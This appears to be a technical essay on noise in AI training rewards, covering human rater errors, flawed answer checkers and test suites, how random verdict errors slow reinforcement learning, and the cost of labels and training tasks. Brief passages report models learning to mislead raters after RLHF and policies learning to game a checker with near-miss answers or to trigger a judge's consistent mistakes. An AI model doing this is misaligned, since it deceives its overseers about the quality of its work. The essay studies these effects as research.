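Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured raters against known answers. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens correctly. In the other, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write tests and run it. Before any RLHF, the readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time and the students 31%. (Both error rates rose after RLHF, as models learned to be more convincing.)

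More students would not have helped much, because they were evidently making the same mistakes. Two students' verdicts correlated at 0.63, while a student's verdict correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If their mistakes had been independent, two students' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Students typically tried two or three simple tests, and their verdicts matched whether a program passed the two easiest tests more closely than whether it was actually correct.

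The time limits were tight, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Jung and colleagues cite research finding that votes between two answers tend to reward perceived helpfulness and do little to enforce factual correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working without AI tools matched carefully verified labels on 81% of uncontroversial pairs and 76% of potentially controversial ones. It also notes that annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths and coding problem. An answer key or a test suite has a large advantage on such tasks.

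### How label noise reaches the reward model

Suppose a fraction f of labels is flipped at random. If people really prefer A with probability q, the labels favour A with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2f) · (q − 1/2)

This is Cai and Li's formula with η = 1 − 2f. If q is 90% and 30% of labels are flipped, 66% of the labels favor A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.7, but A still scores higher. Random noise should therefore make a reward model less confident long before it changes the model's ranking.

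In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, while the predicted probabilities drift towards one half. The claim about accuracy is generous for some models. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but random guessing, which is right half the time, would achieve 71% of a peak accuracy of 70%.

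Wu repeated the exercise on HH-RLHF with two reward models. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, a drop few developers would notice. The average score gap fell by half when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a milder kind of noise, in which some labels are replaced with random ones that are often correct by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them.

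Wu used each noisy reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scored the picks with the clean model. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random. The noisy model's own score for its picks still rose steadily as the number of answers increased, so a developer relying on that score would have thought the answers were improving. Its scores also correlated more strongly with answer length than the clean model's did.

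Label noise does more harm on close pairs. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This test probably overstates the harm in practice, because raters who are guessing would label about half of the close pairs correctly. The harm also depends on the training method. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) finds that plain DPO loses accuracy faster than variants designed for noisy labels.

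An older experiment found both labelling mistakes and a shared preference among raters that differed from the game's goal. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on people's comparisons of short game clips and could check the results against the game's score. People mislabelled 5% to 10% of clips, which had a minor effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the raters favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the reward model learned the wrong goal even though the labels accurately recorded what the raters liked.

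Random errors partly cancel in training, but a reward model can learn a consistent bias and exaggerate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, vagueness or jargon. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models tended to score it higher (+0.36).

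### When raters want different things

Suppose 60% of users want short answers, 40% want long ones, and every label is accurate. A Bradley-Terry reward model will score short answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would produce the same gap if every user chose the short answer 60% of the time, because its scores don't show which users preferred which answer.

Optimisation then turns a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Under the formula for the optimal policy that DPO starts from, with β at 0.05, a reward lead of 0.405 multiplies the odds of a short answer over a long one by exp(0.405/0.05), or about 3,300. If the starting policy wrote both equally often, the 40% who prefer long answers would almost never get one. Real training runs stop before reaching this optimum, but they move towards it.

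A single score can also fail to represent the majority. If three equal groups of people rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, and the best Bradley-Terry fit scores the answers equally, as if nobody had a preference.

Some researchers object to calling disagreement between raters noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; the German word means "end in itself") argues that judgments of helpfulness and harm are inherently subjective and that datasets should publish each annotator's labels. It warns that if the labels are merged, a model earns the same reward for a decisive answer whether raters agreed or were split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the fraction of people who preferred each answer and trains several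 reward functions to represent it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, attributes many of the biases that raters share to ordinary human judgment rather than labelling errors.

The objection is right about the long and short answers, but it can't explain three different ratings of "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating some questions, since a person who holds a real preference should usually give the same answer again. But repetition won't reveal that raters understand the instructions differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently and still disagree with someone who takes it to mean "comforting", even if both value the same things. Finding that out requires asking raters how they understood the instructions.

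Deciding whose labels count as noise can change the outcome. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that rating errors tend to be permissive. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and it could exclude people who are sincerely more permissive along with people who are guessing.

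## How often automatic checkers are wrong, and what random errors do

A maths answer is right or wrong regardless of who judges it, so researchers can measure a checker's errors directly instead of inferring them from disagreement between raters. They collect a model's outputs, use a slower and more careful method to determine which are right, and compare the results with the checker's verdicts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs it rejects.

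Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and it depends on the policy as well as the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a policy is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 855 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so its precision is 99%. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, the same checker accepts 95 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and its precision is 51%.

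### Answer checkers mostly reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on problems from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key, and two people who labelled 1,000 of the same answers nearly always agreed with it. On answers from a strong reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher on every dataset. Recall averaged 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mostly compares text, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the two that parse mathematical notation. Even the best checker therefore rejected about one in fourteen correct answers.

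Rule-based checkers reject right answers because a right answer can take many forms, and a rule covers only the forms its author thought of. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the key is the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the model wrote the equivalent formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the key is π/4 and the model answered 45°. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the key is 1/3. Answers to general science questions vary even more in units and wording, and on those questions the recall of Huang and colleagues' three checkers fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

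Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, counted false negatives without a judge by rewriting answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection must be an error. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four popular checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle. These percentages are not error rates for a training run, since a policy doesn't write every variant equally often, but they show that describing a checker only as "rule-based" omits most of what a reader needs to know.

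These checkers rarely produce false positives, though the off-by-one fault described earlier is one. The answer key can also be wrong, and no checker can repair that fault in the data.

### Test suites often accept wrong programs

Tests can pass wrong programs because they try each program on only a few inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well public tests, the examples that accompany a programming problem, detect wrong programs written by two Qwen3 models. On three benchmarks, the tests caught 82% to 91% of the wrong programs, but 20% to 67% of the programs that passed were wrong.

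Those figures are compatible because the policy's success rate was low. The 67% comes from TACO, a hard benchmark on which, judging by the other numbers, roughly 92% of the larger model's programs were wrong. The public tests let through only 17.5% of the wrong programs, but these still outnumbered the right ones by two to one.

Adding tests helps catch wrong programs, but a stricter suite can also reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite work that expanded the tests of HumanEval, a popular set of short Python tasks, 80-fold and found that measured pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. Another researcher inspected programs that passed the original tests of a similar benchmark, MBPP, but failed an extended version, and found that only about half were wrong. In a third study, a language model wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, but 61.9% of the time its tests were defective and rejected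 the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a script, a test suite or a model.

Xu and colleagues used a script that checks whether a solution to a logic-grid puzzle has the right format and uses only permitted values. The script is rule-based, like the maths checkers, but it has no answer key, and it caught only 35% to 56% of wrong solutions.

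### Model-based checkers tend to accept too much

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues found that a language-model checker made more errors of both kinds than a rule checker. The rule checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Language models are an attractive replacement for rule checkers because they can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle.

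Part of the reason is that rejecting a fluent wrong answer requires finding the mistake, which can be as hard as solving the problem. The extreme case is a model checking its own work without an answer key. Xu and colleagues asked their models to look for errors in their own answers to olympiad problems. The models caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, though at least 95% of the answers they flagged were wrong.

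Checking is easier with an answer key, but models still accept too many wrong answers in difficult cases. Huang and colleagues gave small models only the answers that a rule checker had rejected. About a third of the answers that the 1.5-billion-parameter models accepted were wrong. Even so, a policy trained with both the rule checker and one of these models averaged 57.3% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rule checker alone, though training took 26% longer.

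At least one model errs towards rejection. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Gupta and Joshi, reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a policy's real mistakes.

Taking a majority vote among several models helps less than one might expect because models can share biases, as raters can, and adding more voters doesn't remove a shared bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

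### One number for both kinds of error

A checker that rejects a tenth of right answers gives different rewards from one that accepts a tenth of wrong answers, so their effects on training need to be considered separately. Let a be the false positive rate, b the false negative rate, and p the policy's chance of answering a given question correctly. Assume for now that the errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether the answer is right, not on how the policy wrote it.

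If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Group-relative training subtracts the group's average reward, which is expected to be a + J·p. That leaves these average advantages:

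- right answer: (1 − b) − (a + J·p) = J·(1 − p)
- wrong answer: a − (a + J·p) = −J·p

With a perfect checker, the average advantages of right and wrong answers would be 1 − p and −p, where p is the fraction of answers that are right. Random errors multiply both by J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A general tendency to accept does no harm by itself, because it raises the expected reward of every answer by the same amount and the baseline subtracts that amount.

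The two checkers that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 work out as follows.

- **Rule checker.** A right answer earns 0.896 on average and a wrong one earns 0, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896.
- **Language-model checker.** A right answer earns 0.838 and a wrong one earns 0.336, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

In the earlier group of eight answers with two right, the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation were +0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. With the language-model checker, they average +0.38 and −0.13. They can be far from those averages in any one group, because a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of a reward.

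The same sum puts the other measurements on a common scale. For the public tests and the puzzle script, Xu and colleagues assume the false negative rate is zero, because every correct solution should pass.

| Checker | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Public tests for code (Xu and colleagues) | 9–18% | assumed 0% | 0.82–0.91 |
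| AceMath-7B-RM (El Mansouri and colleagues) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model, MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Puzzle format and value checks (Xu and colleagues) | 44–65% | assumed 0% | 0.35–0.56 |
| Model checking its own answers (Xu and colleagues) | 87–91% | under 1% | 0.09–0.12 |

The rows come from different problems and policies, so small differences between them mean little.

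### What dividing by the standard deviation adds

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, and El Mansouri and colleagues both derive the result for large groups. The gap between the average advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one becomes

J / σ, where σ = √(m(1 − m)) and m = a + J·p

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that this division cancels the factor J completely, because multiplying every reward by a constant also multiplies the standard deviation by that constant. The argument would work if errors shrank each reward smoothly. But a flipped verdict is still a 0 or a 1, so the rewards stay as spread out as before, or spread out further. When the policy is right half the time and the checker flips 10% of verdicts at random, σ stays at 0.5 and the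 gap falls by the full factor of 0.8. When the policy is right 10% of the time, σ rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and the gap falls to 62% of its clean value, which is worse than J alone would suggest. (Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates too, and this may hide part of the loss.)

The division makes little difference for either MATH-500 checker on questions of medium difficulty. At p = 0.5, the gap is 90% of the size it would be without checker errors for the rule checker, and 51% for the language-model checker.

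### Where a preference label would fall

Suppose a person picks the worse of two outputs 25% of the time, regardless of which one is worse. Then a = b = 0.25 and J = 0.5, almost exactly the figure for the language-model checker on MATH-500. A 25% error rate is plausible, since independent mistakes at that rate would produce almost exactly the 63% agreement found for HH-RLHF. An error rate of 17%, which could explain the disagreement over Reddit summaries, would give J = 0.66.

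The comparison is rough because a checker's verdict is itself the reward, while a reward model averages over many thousands of labels before it scores the policy's outputs. Random flips in those labels mainly narrow the gaps between scores, and Hou's argument does apply to that effect. If label noise shrinks every gap by the same proportion, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shrinkage.

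A checker's random errors reach the policy directly, and only the averaging in the training loop reduces them. However, J for a single label does not account for biases that raters share or for the reward model's own mistakes. It also assumes that one output is really better, so it does not apply to differences in taste.

### Experiments with added errors

Rad and colleagues used J to predict how the policy changes over time. In the simplest version, where w is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate,

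dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero, nothing changes on average. As long as J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", and estimate that training with a checker at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

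To test the effect of random checker errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts of a full test suite at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run, with no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
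|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning every time. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete, given that the checker only slightly favored wrong programs. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may have written longer outputs, which the software cut off and scored as zero, so the true J may have been lower than intended.

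The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the table does not establish that they would have reached the same final accuracy. It is better evidence that noise slows learning ("rate") than that it leaves the final result unchanged ("not fate").

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, came closer to testing the endpoint. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and added one kind of random error at a time, at rates of 20% and 50%. The errors slowed learning, but the models mostly reached a similar final score. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, in which OLMo 3 7B finished lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

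The best-known demonstration that training can tolerate reward errors comes from Lv and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi. Lv and colleagues inverted the reward for every answer to 40% of the questions, so only wrong answers to those questions were rewarded. Averaged over all questions, J was 0.2. Training still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when trained on clean rewards.

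Huang and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on the same benchmark with their own prompt and marking script, so much of the rise from 4.82% probably came from the model learning to present answers in the expected form, which takes little information. Qwen models have also improved on this benchmark when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Why noisy training works better than noisy selection

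Hou ran a smaller experiment that shows how much training averages out random checker errors. OLMo-2 1B was trained on GSM8K, grade-school math word problems, while a fixed share of the checker's verdicts was flipped. With 10% flipped, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from clean rewards, so any loss was too small to measure. With 30% flipped, which makes J 0.4, they kept 61% and 83%.

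Hou then used the same faulty checker to choose one of 32 answers from the untrained model. A perfect checker would have raised accuracy from about 21% to 77%. Accuracy reached 53% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 29% with 30% flipped.

If two of 32 answers to a question are right, a checker that flips 10% of its verdicts will accept about 1.8 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, so a random choice among the accepted answers is right less than 40% of the time. Selection relies on this one set of verdicts, while training combines thousands, and their errors push the policy in no consistent direction as long as they are random.

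### Which error costs more

In Rad and colleagues' table, the two settings with J = 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, and false negatives did less harm than false positives. The formula for the advantage gap, J/σ, offers an explanation. On a question the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, rejecting 70% of right answers gives a σ of 0.19 and a gap of 1.56. Accepting 70% of wrong answers instead gives a σ of 0.44 and a gap of 0.68. The few right answers are harder to pick out when most wrong answers earn the same reward.

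By the same formula, false positives do less harm than false negatives once the policy is right more than half the time, because there are fewer wrong answers for the checker to accept.

That may explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite result from Rad and colleagues. In that study, false negatives lowered the accuracy of smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K faster than false positives did. GSM8K's grade-school problems are easier than the Python tasks, so the models may have spent much of their training above the halfway point. If this conjecture is right, advice to avoid one kind of error should specify how hard the questions are.

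Another option is to ignore a checker's acceptances and learn only from its rejections. Xu and colleagues trained policies to avoid outputs that a checker had rejected, and skipped questions on which it had rejected every output. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, averaged over five benchmarks. GRPO with the same faulty rewards reached 48.9%. The method suits checkers whose rejections are reliable, such as tests and format rules, but would work poorly with a maths answer checker.

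### Results that limit the theory

In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The equation treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from the inverted questions can affect how it answers the rest. It is unclear why this made Llama collapse but barely affected Qwen.

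The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code in which inverting every reward in up to 15% of groups left the best validation score within 2 points of a clean run. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

A likely reason is that individual flips can affect groups in which every answer is right, while inverting the whole group does not. Inverting all eight rewards turns eight 1s into eight 0s, which are still equal, so the group still has no effect. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is wrong. When exactly one is wrong, GRPO gives that right answer an advantage of −2.65, the most extreme value possible in a group of eight. These errors cancel over many groups, but they make each update less accurate.

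Real checkers' errors probably fall between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight outputs, though some of that correlation may come from the outputs sharing a difficult question. If a policy usually gives angles in degrees and the answer key is in radians, the checker will reject all of its right answers, and the policy will learn nothing from that question.

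A KL penalty also changes where training ends. It pulls the policy back towards its starting point equally strongly however often the checker is wrong, while errors weaken the push from the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training therefore settles at a strictly lower accuracy than with clean rewards, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their equation.

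How much lower depends on β, the weight of the penalty. Under the earlier formula for the optimal policy, training with a checker of index J multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). Suppose the policy starts out right 10% of the time. If β is 0.05, the limit is above 99.9% for both J = 1 and J = 0.5. If β is 0.25, the limit is 86% for J = 1 and 45% for J = 0.5.

In El Mansouri and colleagues' own experiments, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points and depended heavily on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without PPO's limit on the size of updates. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so part of the damage came from the training setup.

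Extra computing power does not reliably make up for a poor checker. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the gap in accuracy persisted as the number of outputs per question increased, with sharply diminishing returns. Rad and colleagues had expected more outputs to help, but in their equation they only make each update more precise and do not change J. The result therefore does not rule out that longer training could close the gap.

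The largest gap between theory and practice is that real errors are seldom random. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If right and wrong answers were equally common, 81% accuracy would mean J = 0.62, which should be ample if the errors were random. But when a judge makes the same mistake every time, the policy can learn to trigger it, and the error may then do far more harm than its initial frequency suggests.

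### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, subtracting a from each reward and dividing by J gives a score with the right average. When a and b don't vary between questions, this is close to raising the learning rate, which is how Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction. Dividing by J enlarges the random part of the signal along with the useful part, so the correction helps less as J approaches zero.

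Correcting for checker errors has brought modest gains in practice. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on a labelled sample and improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule checker. That correction failed in a separate study where the answer keys contained a model's typical mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

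### Why accuracy measured before training may not last

A checker's error rates are averages over a particular sample of outputs, so they can change as training changes the outputs, even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a script rejects 2% of right answers that are plain numbers and 40% of those that are formulas. If a tenth of the policy's right answers are formulas and the rest are plain numbers, the false negative rate is 5.8%. If the policy improves until half of its right answers are formulas, the rate rises to 21%.

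Huang and colleagues found that the checkers had lower recall on answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the strong models solved problems whose answers are complicated to write down. A script that works well at the start of training may therefore limit the policy's improvement near the end.

Wrong answers can also become more convincing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of language-model checkers that work without an answer key. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that one checker caught fell from 68% to 17%. At 17%, J could not exceed 0.17 even if the checker never rejected a right answer. The checker rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, which matter most for further progress, and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

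The policy can also adapt to the checker, and in two of Egashira and colleagues' runs the error rates at the start did not show how this would turn out. In one run, the checker rejected right answers that used a common form of mathematical notation. The policy dropped the notation, the false negatives largely disappeared, and accuracy caught up with the clean run. In the other, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50 the policy had learned to give near misses, and the false positive rate had risen to nearly 1.

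Drift does not always occur. Gupta and Joshi report that when a researcher trained a model on MBPP's original tests, the share of rewards going to programs that failed the extended tests did not grow over 800 steps. They also caution that most evidence for drift in checkers with an answer key comes from comparing fixed sets of outputs rather than from following one policy through training.

They recommend estimating J on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run. This takes a fair amount of careful marking. If a checker accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers, its estimated false positive rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. Late in training, a developer may have to look through several hundred outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

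## What each kind of feedback costs, and the quality of the data

Marking several hundred outputs by hand is part of the price of a computed reward, even if each of the checker's verdicts costs almost nothing. Every source of scores has a fixed cost, which the developer pays before the first score arrives, and a cost per score, which grows with the length of the run. With F for the fixed cost, c for the cost per score and N for the number of scores,

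total cost = F + c · N

When people score every output, the fixed cost F is small and the cost per output c is large. A checker and a reward model both have a large F and a small c. With a reward model, the developer buys a limited number of preference labels, and a computer then produces the scores.

### The price of a label

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each. Their raters compared video clips one or two seconds long and usually answered in three to five seconds, so 5,000 labels took about five hours, which the team priced at the US minimum wage. The same run also needed a day of computing, which cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, the team saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

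Text takes longer to judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the company Skywork AI estimates that each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. A five-minute pair at $0.70 would mean a wage of $8.40 an hour. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so a team that had to hire every annotator might spend more.

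Specialists charge far more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Headline rates like these can mislead because pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from advertisements, shows that median rates for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

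The developer also pays the company that finds the experts. Mercor, which recruits them for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, an engineer who earns $120 an hour costs the developer $180 an hour. If the engineer takes five minutes to make one careful comparison, that label costs $15, at least 20 times as much as any of Skywork's labels.

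Developers usually buy labels in bulk. Lambert describes a small contract as one of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor are still settling the instructions during the first weeks, so the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches. A team that discards a quarter of its labels pays a third more for each one it keeps.

### The price of a checker

A script that compares two numbers takes almost no computing time. Other checkers take more. For example, Huang and colleagues added a small model to a rule checker, which made training take 26% longer. But for most new computed rewards, the main expense is writing the tasks.

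In early 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training environments. An environment is the setting in which a policy acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Each task in it combines an instruction with a grader. Several interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Complex software engineering tasks occasionally cost $20,000.

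The environment can add to the cost. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that a website replica often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

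Market totals don't separate spending on labels from spending on environments. Mercor sells both, and its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from AI model developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

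Developers also buy records of people working. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about Chinese data companies, lists prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a work task recorded from start to finish. These records can serve as demonstrations, but someone still has to write a grader before the task can be used for reinforcement learning.

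Graders need testing too. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. A second expert can also try the task without seeing the answer, to confirm that it can be solved. If that takes two hours at $120 an hour, the check alone costs $240, more than the cheapest tasks.

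Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay for this care because a bad task wastes computing time. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, it costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts then costs $480, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400. By this estimate, a developer who buys a $200 task with a broken grader wastes 12 times its price on computing.

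Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, and its assumptions favour the argument. Mechanize takes the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question when it trained R1-Zero. With 16 attempts, the figures fall to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. The argument still holds for long tasks but is weak for short maths answers, which use far fewer tokens.

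### A break-even calculation

A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 samples per prompt, needs 1,000 × 256 × 16 = 4,096,000 scores.

At $0.40 per score, the middle of Skywork's range, human scoring for the whole run would cost about $1.6 million. Each training step needs 4,096 scores before the policy can change. At the pace of Skywork's annotators, people would take between ten days and two weeks to produce them, so the whole run would last more than 25 years.

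A reward model avoids both problems. If 100,000 labels are enough to train it, the labeling costs $40,000, and the model produces about 41 scores for every label used in training.

The table adds a checker under three assumptions about its tasks. It leaves out the computing time for scoring, which is small for all the automatic methods. The $20,000 for engineering and auditing is only an illustration.

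| Source of the scores | Fixed cost | Human cost per score | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| People score every output | near $0 | $0.40 | $1,638,400 |
| Reward model, 100,000 ordinary labels at $0.40 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Reward model, 100,000 expert labels at $15 | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Checker, existing problems with answer keys | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Checker, 1,000 new tasks at $200 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
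| Checker, 1,000 new tasks at $2,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |

A checker becomes cheaper than having people score everything after F / $0.40 scores. With existing problems, that is 50,000 scores, which the run reaches in its 13th step. With 1,000 tasks at $200 each, it is 500,000 scores, or about 122 steps. At $2,000 per task, it is 5 million, more than the whole run needs.

Few developers would pay people to score everything, so it is more useful to compare the checker with the reward model. Both cost little per score, so the length of the run hardly affects which is cheaper. The checker is cheaper if its fixed cost is below $40,000. Even if each reward-model score cost a tenth of a cent more in computing time, the break-even point would rise only to about $44,000.

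For $40,000, a developer could buy 200 tasks at the lowest price Barber and Denain report. The run has room for 256,000 prompts, so each task would come up 1,280 times. To use each task only ten times, the developer would need 25,600 tasks at no more than $1.56 each. The developer could get school and competition maths problems with existing answer keys at that price, but not new office or software tasks.

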